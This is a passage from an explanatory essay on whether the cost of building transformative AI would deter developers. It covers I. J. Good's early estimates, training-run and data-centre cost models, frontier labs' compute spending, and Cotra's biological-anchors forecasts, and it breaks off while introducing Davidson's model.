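# The cost of building transformative AI, and whether it would deter anyone

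## The question and the argument in outline

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. No system has had that effect. The question of whether anyone would pay for one predates most of the field. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. He named a cost and wrote that the machine "would be cheap at the price".

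According to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, Good put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars. That is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

Good expected a high cost because the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). He allowed that his figure might be too high, since electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. His view of how cost rises with intelligence has held up better than the figure. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would then need only a "further small percentage increase in cost". People could educate that machine, teach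 it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor. If this is right, most of the money is spent before the machine is worth much, and a small extra payment at the end adds most of the value.

### What Good thought the machine was worth

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered what such a machine would be worth. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could, for double the cost, build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. He borrowed an estimate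 that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, which he called a "megakeynes".

His first reservation was about money. Simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of a Keynes, which was £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. Even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". His second reservation was that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make it redundant. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the result could be Utopia or human extermination, and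 that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

With numbers like these, the price hardly affects the decision. Spending a millikeynes for a chance at a megakeynes breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success, provided that success really is a gain. If the machine could also cause a loss of the same size, the decision depends almost entirely on which outcome is more likely. The calculation also counts value to the whole world. A company that built Good's machine would not collect a megakeynes, just as Keynes never collected £100,000 million.

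The sums involved have grown since then. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is roughly three times the level of two years earlier, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, about forty times the top of Good's 1962 range without adjusting for inflation.

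### Terms

The difference between "transformative AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) matters for questions of cost, though many people use the terms interchangeably. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy. Bowden's machine would be AGI without being transformative, because it would cost more than the people whose work it could do. A collection of narrower systems might transform the economy even if none of them were general.

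Most cost models deal with AI that can do most or all human work, but that description is ambiguous. The discussion notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group* distinguish a machine that is at least as good as people at every skill from one that is merely competitive with people overall. By the time a machine matched people at every skill, it would be far ahead of them at many, so it would presumably come later and cost more than a merely competitive one. Being competitive is a weak test, since a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a worker.

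Developers train a model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model to serve users or do work. Developers pay for training before most of the revenue arrives, while the cost of inference grows with use. Engineers measure the computation in both by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. (They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.) Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and effective compute is that total adjusted for better algorithms, which get more capability from each operation. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and they are usually among the most expensive to train.

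Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent up front on lasting assets such as chips, servers and data centres. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent out computing on the largest scale. A company that buys $10 billion of chips can spread that cost over everything it uses them for. If the chips last four years and a training run occupies all of them for three months, the run uses a sixteenth of their life, so its amortised cost is $625 million. Somebody still has to provide the full $10 billion before the run can start.

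Revenue figures need similar care because some are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed to an annual revenue run rate of half a trillion dollars. That means sales of roughly $125 billion a quarter, but not necessarily half a trillion over the previous twelve months. The two numbers are close for a company growing slowly, but they can be very far apart for a young AI company whose sales double within a year.

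Present value is what a future sum is worth today. A sum *F* that arrives in *t* years, discounted at a yearly rate *r*, has a present value of *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 10 per cent, $1 trillion in ten years is worth about $386 billion now; at 5 per cent, it is worth about $614 billion. Builders of AI spend money long before they earn it back, so the choice of discount rate alone can determine whether the project looks profitable.

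The private return on a project is the gain to whoever pays for it, and the social return is the combined gain or loss to everyone. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than the decision-maker. Keynes produced a very large beneficial externality. An AI catastrophe would be a harmful one, because most of the people it hurt would have had no say in building the system and no share in its profits.

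### The four premises

The claim that high cost will not deter the building of transformative AI can be set out as four premises:

1. The cost is finite and within reach.
2. For some builder, the expected return exceeds the cost.
3. That builder can raise the money.
4. The risk of catastrophe does not reverse the decision.

All of the conditions have to hold for the same builder. A government that has the money but doesn't want to build doesn't meet them, and neither does a start-up that wants to build but lacks the money. One builder that meets them all is enough, so showing that nearly every company in the world could never afford the project doesn't weaken the argument.

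The premise about cost is false if transformative AI requires something money cannot buy. There may not be enough chips or electricity at any price within a given decade, or the obstacle may be an idea that nobody has had. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1977, in a remark quoted by Muehlhauser, that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he expected it to take anywhere from five to 500 years. A large enough budget can fund the project and hire many researchers, but it cannot guarantee that any of them will have the necessary idea. People who think that more computing power will suffice are assuming that the necessary ideas already exist, and the premise is only as secure as that assumption.

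The premise about return needs a little algebra. Let *V* be the present value of the system to the world, *s* the share of it that the builder keeps, *p* the chance that the project succeeds and *C* its cost. The premise says that

*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*

Suppose that the project costs $1 trillion, has a one in ten chance of succeeding and would leave the builder with a twentieth of the value. Then *V* must exceed $200 trillion, so the premise can be false even if the machine would be enormously valuable. Rivals might copy the machine and push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it, which would make *s* small. The gains might take decades to arrive, so their discounted value, *V*, would be small. Or the builder might be wrong about *p*, which nobody can observe in advance. A government may also count military advantage and gains to its citizens as returns, so the premise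 could be true for a state even if it is false for every company.

Even a project that would be profitable may fail to raise the money. Investors have to believe in the return before there is a machine to show them, which worried Good in 1965. A fund might also put a million dollars on a one-in-ten chance of a hundredfold gain but refuse to stake everything it owns at the same odds. Good expected that, by about 1980, people and machines working closely together would achieve enough to encourage large grants for further development. Commercial AI has followed a similar path, though later than he expected and with customers and shareholders in place of donors. Funding in stages makes the premise easier to satisfy, since nobody has to pay the whole cost at once, but it also means the money can stop at any stage. In Bank of America's November survey, cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital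 Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

The premise about risk is false if a builder who has the money and expects a profit holds back because the machine might do catastrophic harm, or if a government forbids the project for that reason. The premise concerns what builders will do, not whether the risk is acceptable. A company that would keep much of the gain and bear only a small part of a disaster may go ahead with a project whose social return is negative, in which case the premise is true and the world is worse off. Good's 1965 paper does not fully support either side. He opened it by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but he called the machine the last invention that man need ever make provided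 that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

### What "deter" can mean

The claim that cost will deter development could refer to any of three outcomes, and each needs quite different evidence.

One possible effect of cost is that nobody builds transformative AI. For that to happen, at least one premise must be false, and stay false, for every company, state and alliance of states. This is hard to show while chips and algorithms keep improving, because a price that nobody can afford today may be affordable later. Only a permanent obstacle would be enough, such as a necessary idea that nobody ever finds or a risk that every capable builder always takes seriously.

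Another possibility is that only a few can afford to build transformative AI. Good imagined the first two machines in America and Russia, and thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. A price that excludes all but a handful of companies and governments does not prevent transformative AI, but it determines who controls it and leaves a regulator with fewer parties to watch. The same price could therefore worry someone who fears concentrated power and reassure someone who fears reckless developers.

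The remaining possibility is that building comes later. Suppose the system would cost *C* today, the cost halves every *h* years, and the richest willing builder can spend *B*. The wait is then *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) years. With a cost of $10 trillion, a budget of $1 trillion and a halving time of two years, the wait is about 6.6 years. If the cost were ten times higher, at $100 trillion, the wait would only double, to about 13 years. So long as costs keep falling at a steady rate, even a very large error in the estimate of today's cost changes the date by years but doesn't prevent the system from being built. If costs stop falling, the formula no longer applies and the delay can become indefinite.

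Governments have cut AI funding before. According to accounts collected by Muehlhauser, the United States government cancelled its funding of machine translation after a 1966 advisory report saw no prospect of useful results, and the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill around 1973. Both governments seem to have acted more out of doubt about results than concern about cost. In the notation above, they lowered their estimate of *p*. By 1970, Good had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Investment rose again in the early 1980s, when companies found that "expert systems", programs built for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders, could save them millions of dollars a year.

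## What a frontier AI system costs today

The cost of a frontier model can mean any of four sums. The first, and usually the smallest, is the cost of the final training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model a company releases. The second is the cost of all the research and development behind it, including experiments, abandoned models and salaries. The third is the cost of the data centres, whose owners pay for buildings and chips before anyone can train a model in them. The fourth is the cost of inference, which a company pays for as long as people use the model.

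These sums can differ by a factor of twenty for a single model. They also overlap, because a company that owns a data centre recovers the price by charging rent, and that rent is part of its tenants' bills for research and inference. Adding the price of the data centre to those bills counts the same chips twice.

A builder deciding whether a project will be profitable should compare the expected return with its total spending on research, training and inference over the years. The price of the data centres matters more for whether the builder can raise the money. The cost of the final training run gets most of the attention, but it is too small a figure to use for either judgement.

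### The final training run

Companies rarely publish what a training run cost, so most available figures are outside estimates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Stanford University and the research organisation Epoch AI, presents one of the most detailed public models of these costs. The researchers started with a database of 796 notable AI models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these they selected 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

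Their preferred method starts with the price of the hardware. Chips sit in servers with memory and ordinary processors, and a fast network connects the servers. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the price of a chip by about 1.64 to include the server, then by 1.23 to include the network, so a $10,000 chip costs about $20,000 once installed in a cluster. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, were harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. Their estimates for the fourth generation ranged from about $2,200, roughly what the chip costs to make, to about $12,100, the market price of a comparable chip. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, which could be wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction.

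To amortise the price of the hardware, Cottier and colleagues charged each run with the value its chips lose while it lasts. They set the rate at which chips lose value, mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a one-year-old chip worth about 72 per cent of its purchase price. The amortised cost of a run is then approximately

start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

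A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the last two terms multiply to about 0.32. If a company buys a cluster for $100 million and starts training a year later, the cluster is by then worth about $72 million, and a three-month run costs about $5.8 million. Spreading the purchase price evenly over four years would give $6.25 million, so the two methods differ little here.

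Energy is a separate cost, calculated by multiplying the number of chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the price of electricity. Across the models in the sample, energy averaged 9 per cent of the combined cost of hardware and energy. AI chips averaged 44 per cent, the rest of the servers 29 per cent and the network 17 per cent.

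By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, the two most expensive publicly announced runs at the time. Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs by multiplying chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud company. These estimates were about twice as high on average, as expected, since many developers own their hardware or have negotiated a discount. The growth rates were almost the same under both methods, which is some reassurance, but both use the same estimates of chip-hours, so an error in those would affect both.

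They included staff costs for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. For these they also counted the compute used for experiments, fine-tuning and failed attempts, assuming that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. The amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-4 came to $90 million. Depending on the model, pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

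The staff figures are the weakest part of the cost model. Cottier and colleagues counted the names on each research paper and, for every system except Gemini Ultra, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project while it lasted, with a plausible range from a twentieth to four fifths. Gemini Ultra's paper listed 941 people and GPT-4's listed 284, but the difference may reflect how the two companies give credit more than how many staff they paid. The cost model also leaves out the cost of acquiring training data and of the data centre beyond the cluster.

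### How fast the cost of a run has grown

The amortised cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues projected this growth forward from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about a billion dollars to train by the start of 2027. GPT-4's cost of $40 million, growing 2.4 times a year for 3.8 years, gives $1.1 billion. Growth of 2.0 times a year would give about $560 million, and 2.9 times would give $2.3 billion.

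This forecast is now out of date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts the current growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Over four years, that rate multiplies the cost by 150, while growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies it by 33. If GPT-4's $40 million had grown at the faster rate all along, the largest run would cost about $4.7 billion at the start of 2027. This figure is projected from one old estimate, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

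The two rates may differ partly because they cover different systems. The older sample starts in 2016 and includes game-playing and image-generating systems such as AlphaZero and DALL-E, while Epoch AI's current trend in training compute covers language models since 2020. When Cottier and colleagues excluded models trained on Google's chips, whose prices they had to guess, their rate rose to about 3 times a year.

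The higher rate fits Epoch AI's other figures. The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. Together these imply that spending has grown about 3.4 times a year (5 divided by 1.49). Cheaper computing therefore accounts for only a small part of the growth in compute, and developers have paid for the rest with larger budgets.

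A limit on the length of training runs may push budgets up further. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worth doing. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one still finishing a very long run. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months in about 2027. After that, developers who want to keep training compute growing at the same rate will have to use more chips at once, which raises the upfront cost.

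### The research behind the run

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined whether this split was unusual. It used data from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

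| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models that never came out. The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their own documents, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu divided the operations each model needed by what a chip can do in an hour, assuming that it works at 15 to 35 per cent of its top speed for most of the training, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. One product matters a good deal to the result. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train,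 and without the Hailuo family the company's share falls to 12.2 per cent, close to the other two. (That figure is somewhat too low, because the research behind Hailuo is still in the total.)

A tenth is much less than Cottier and colleagues had assumed. If developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, the final run should account for at least a quarter of the total. But Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the work that led to one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research computing in a year, whether or not it led to a release. Denain and Wu also counted money rather than operations, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The yearly total is more useful to a company deciding whether it can afford to stay in the field, because the company cannot tell beforehand which ideas will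 work and has to pay for the failures too.

The older cost model is roughly consistent with OpenAI's spending of about $500 million on all its final training runs, if one AI model accounted for most of that spending. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, the largest run of early 2025 would have cost a little over $200 million in amortised terms, or a little over $400 million at rental prices.

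The best-known example of a cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its technical report, the company put the training cost at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, but many people who repeated the figure left out that qualification.

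There is no reason to think the figure was false. It is the cost of the final training run at rental prices, and it can be compared with other final-run costs calculated the same way. It excludes salaries, failed experiments and serving the model to users, and it is far below the price of the machines. DeepSeek trained on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to provide the chip-hours counted in the figure. If each chip cost $30,000 with its share of the servers and network, an assumption made only for illustration, the cluster cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research computing as Z.ai's or MiniMax's did, the company spent between $25 million and $45 million on research computing in total. DeepSeek-V3 was still far cheaper than the American leaders' models on any of these measures, but a newcomer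 with $5.6 million could not have reproduced the project from scratch.

A company that follows the leaders may be able to skip some of the exploration, because it can read their papers, train on their models' outputs or simply know that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, which MiniMax seems to do and Z.ai does not, but they considered three companies too few to settle the matter. If the effect is real, the first company to build transformative AI would not benefit from it, because it would have nobody to copy. Its cost *C* would be closer to OpenAI's $5 billion than to the $500 million that went into the finished models.

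### Inference and the whole compute bill

The chips that train a model can also run it, and developers can shift them between the two as demand changes, so it is hard to say how much a company spends on each. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. The prospectus gives the cost of serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

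In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion of this, or 27 per cent, and free access to Claude took up to $640 million. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total. A year earlier the share for paying customers had been as high as 44 per cent, so spending on research has grown faster than spending on inference, even though the number of customers rose steeply.

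The low share of spending that goes to inference may partly reflect a shortage of chips, as well as cheaper inference. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded the computing it has available, and a company can't spend money on serving requests that it has no chips to handle. The ratio also may not hold for transformative AI. A system that did most human work would be running all the time in a great many copies, and inference could then cost far more than the research that produced the system.

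Inference can be a very small part of a smaller company's spending. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on research computing, $72 million on staff and only $9 million on inference. It estimated that in all of 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The Anthropic figures are less certain than Z.ai's because they are based on press reports from before the prospectus.

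According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. The company's amended prospectus supports this estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, higher than in the same period of 2025. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, and subtracting first-half spending leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

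Some of the increase reflects a higher price. Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The company said this capacity costs significantly more than its long-term agreements. Such spending is a poor guide to how many operations a developer performs, because the price of a chip-hour can vary widely with how early the developer orders it.

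OpenAI started from a higher level and has grown a little more slowly, roughly tripling each year while Anthropic has roughly quadrupled. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives both figures and reports that the data centres OpenAI rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks that including them might raise OpenAI's total computing by about a quarter.

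Computing is the largest expense at these companies, but not the only one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) combined press reports of OpenAI's third quarter, in which the company lost that amount on revenue of about $10 billion. This implies total costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, on the company's adjusted measure. If $50 billion of computing were spread evenly over the year, it would account for $12.5 billion of that.

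These bills are much smaller than the hyperscalers' total capital spending, so that total is a poor measure of what a frontier model costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers or ran systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. A developer that wanted to spend several times more on computing could in principle rent existing chips by outbidding their current users.

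### The data centre

Training Gemini Ultra required about 35 megawatts of electrical capacity, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which extrapolates the trend to a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2029. The largest AI data centres are already approaching that size, and Epoch AI finds that developers can build one in about two years.

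In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, not cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI modelled a centre that belongs to an American hyperscaler, takes all its power from the grid and uses one type of Nvidia server. An actual centre could cost much more or less. Epoch AI has elsewhere given a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of power for the whole facility, the same centres cost closer to $30 billion, about a third less.

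Electricity is a small part of the cost. The model assumes that the equipment draws 71 per cent of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to this, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, the electricity bill is about $590 million a year. Doubling the price of power would raise the yearly cost of the data centre by about 7 per cent. The bill alone will not deter anyone who can afford the chips, though getting a connection to the grid may be very hard.

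Spread evenly over five years, the $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year, and operating costs bring the total to $8.5 billion a year. A training run that uses this whole data centre for three months costs a quarter of that, or about $2.1 billion. A nine-month run would cost $6.4 billion.

Epoch AI also estimates the yearly cost at about $8.5 billion, but the two estimates agree partly by luck. Its model counts 24 per cent of the price of servers and network equipment, and 13 per cent of the price of the buildings, as a cost each year. These percentages include the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. Dividing by five leaves out that return, which makes the estimate too low, but it also writes off the buildings much too quickly, which raises the estimate by about the same amount.

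The useful life of the chips matters more than either. If they last three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and the cost of the three-month run to $3.3 billion. If they last seven, the yearly cost is $7 billion and the run costs about $1.8 billion. Nobody has yet used this generation of chips for seven years, so the owners are partly guessing when they decide how much to charge.

Suppose final runs still take about a tenth of a leading developer's research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. A company that did one three-month run of this size each year would then spend roughly $21 billion a year on research computing in total. OpenAI expects to spend more than twice that on all its computing this year. The leading developers can therefore already pay for a run that fills a one-gigawatt data centre, as long as somebody else has built it.

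The owner of an AI data center has to pay the full $38 billion for the land, the building and the servers before a training run can begin, and it recovers that money over years, if at all. A three-month run uses up about $1.9 billion of what the owner bought, leaving some $36 billion still tied up in the site. The same was true of GPT-4 on a smaller scale. The hardware that trained it cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the run.

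The low amortised figure also depends on somebody using the data centre afterwards. The run costs $2.1 billion if customers want inference or another developer wants to train a model. Otherwise, the owner has to charge nearly the whole $38 billion to that one run, less whatever it can get for the used chips. A developer planning an ordinary model can be fairly sure that the chips will stay in use. A developer planning a far larger system than any before it, in the hope that it will be transformative, can be much less sure, because its failure might make everyone else stop buying computing power.

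Developers can pass this risk to others by renting. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the owner still has to raise the $38 billion, and will usually want a long contract in return. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. About $121 billion of the total is committed to Google, and according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google the agreed minimum whether or not it uses the chips.

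## Estimates of what transformative AI would cost to build

A leading developer can already pay about $2.1 billion for a training run that fills a one-gigawatt data centre for three months. It is much harder to say whether transformative AI would take one run of that size or a million. Most forecasts use the same few quantities, which Epoch AI laid out in a guide to the best-known of them. They fit into one formula:

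*C* = *R* ÷ (*G* × *D*)

The cost of the final training run is *C* = *R* / (*G* × *D*), where *R* is the number of operations the run would need with the algorithms of some base year, *G* is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since then, and *D* is the number of operations a dollar buys. If *R* is 10^30, *G* is 10 and *D* is 10^18, the run costs $100 billion.

### Three worked cases

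*GATE* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, gives a price for computing that is easy to check. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs around $40,000, so a dollar spent on chips buys nearly 10^18 operations over a year of continuous work. This calculation overstates the price of computing by counting only one year of the chip's life, and understates it by leaving out the servers, the network and idle time. These errors roughly cancel, since an H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at 35 per cent of its top speed gives about 6 × 10^17 operations per dollar.

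That price is for the start of 2025. If the number of operations a dollar buys has since grown by 49 per cent a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend for AI chips, a dollar now buys about 2 × 10^18 operations.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. The requirements in the table below are based on the algorithms of July 2020. At that rate, training would be about 1,000 times as efficient by late 2026.

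| Operations required with 2020 algorithms | Cost now with 2020 algorithms | Cost now with current algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| 3 × 10^34 | $15,000 trillion | $15 trillion |
| 10^38 | $50 million trillion | $50,000 trillion |

Several companies could pay for the $5 billion run. The $15 trillion run would cost about twenty times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest in 2026. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the $50,000 trillion run would cost about 450 years of that output.

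The requirement affects the cost far more than any other part of the formula, raising it by a factor of ten million between the top row and the bottom. GATE allows the price of computing to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If algorithms had improved by only 30 per cent a year, the gain since 2020 would be about 5, and the costs in the last column would be about 200 times higher. The experiments and failed models behind a final run might multiply its cost by ten, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. A tenfold increase would matter a great deal to a company considering the $5 billion run, but it would hardly affect anyone's view of the other two.

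### Biological anchors

The three requirements are medians from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra treated the human brain as evidence that some amount of computing is enough to produce general intelligence. But a brain's abilities come partly from one person's learning and partly from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it isn't obvious what to count. She worked out six possible answers, or "anchors".

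Half of them assume a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, that performs about 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She calculated the training compute by multiplying this rate by the length of each lesson and the number of lessons. The length of a lesson, which she called the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. The number of lessons grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

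Cotra's example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed lessons of one hour, a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain that performs 10^11 operations a second, and three billion parameters. On her scaling rule, the model needs about 65 billion lessons, so

3,600 seconds × 10^11 operations × 65 billion lessons ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

At 10^17 operations per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the run would have cost $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had tried it, since the result would not have been worth much.

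Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, which is how long it takes to get feedback on a model's performance. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, but it may take months or years to see whether a model can master a new profession. Cotra thought that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The usual training methods are far less efficient. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs. If a model has to acquire the ability to learn efficiently during training, each round of feedback might take as long as an animal's generation. The horizon could be shorter, though, because human trainers can reward a sensible step without waiting to see where it leads, and a model might build long plans out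 of short steps.

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median operations | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network somewhat larger than the brain, with lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with lessons of a year or more | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
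| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 45%, together with long horizon |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with lessons of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | (see above) |
| Evolution | The computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | More than any of these | n/a | 10% |

Cotra acknowledged that the probabilities depended on intuitions that vary from person to person. The medians also don't show much of the spread. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution covers more than 20 powers of ten.

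Events since 2020 have ruled out some of the lowest estimates. Cotra had already assigned less probability to the lowest costs, because a company would probably have built a transformative model if it were that cheap. At current prices and with current algorithms, a training run at the lifetime anchor's median would cost about $5 million. Her argument is stronger now because developers have spent far more than that on single runs without transforming the economy.

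The short-horizon median is also close to being tested. Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since late 2023, they now take about 5 × 10^27. With the thousandfold gain from algorithms, that is equivalent to 5 × 10^30 operations in 2020, half the short-horizon median. This estimate combines two rough trends and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it suggests that the next few years will show whether the $5 billion case was realistic. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* already treats the version with lessons of a few seconds as ruled out, since models can do most tasks that take a person seconds but are still not AGI.

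### Davidson, GATE and Barak

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, focuses on the gap between partly and fully capable systems. His best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could readily do 20 per cent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. If the less capable system cost $1 billion to train, training the fully capable one at the same date would cost $10 trillion.

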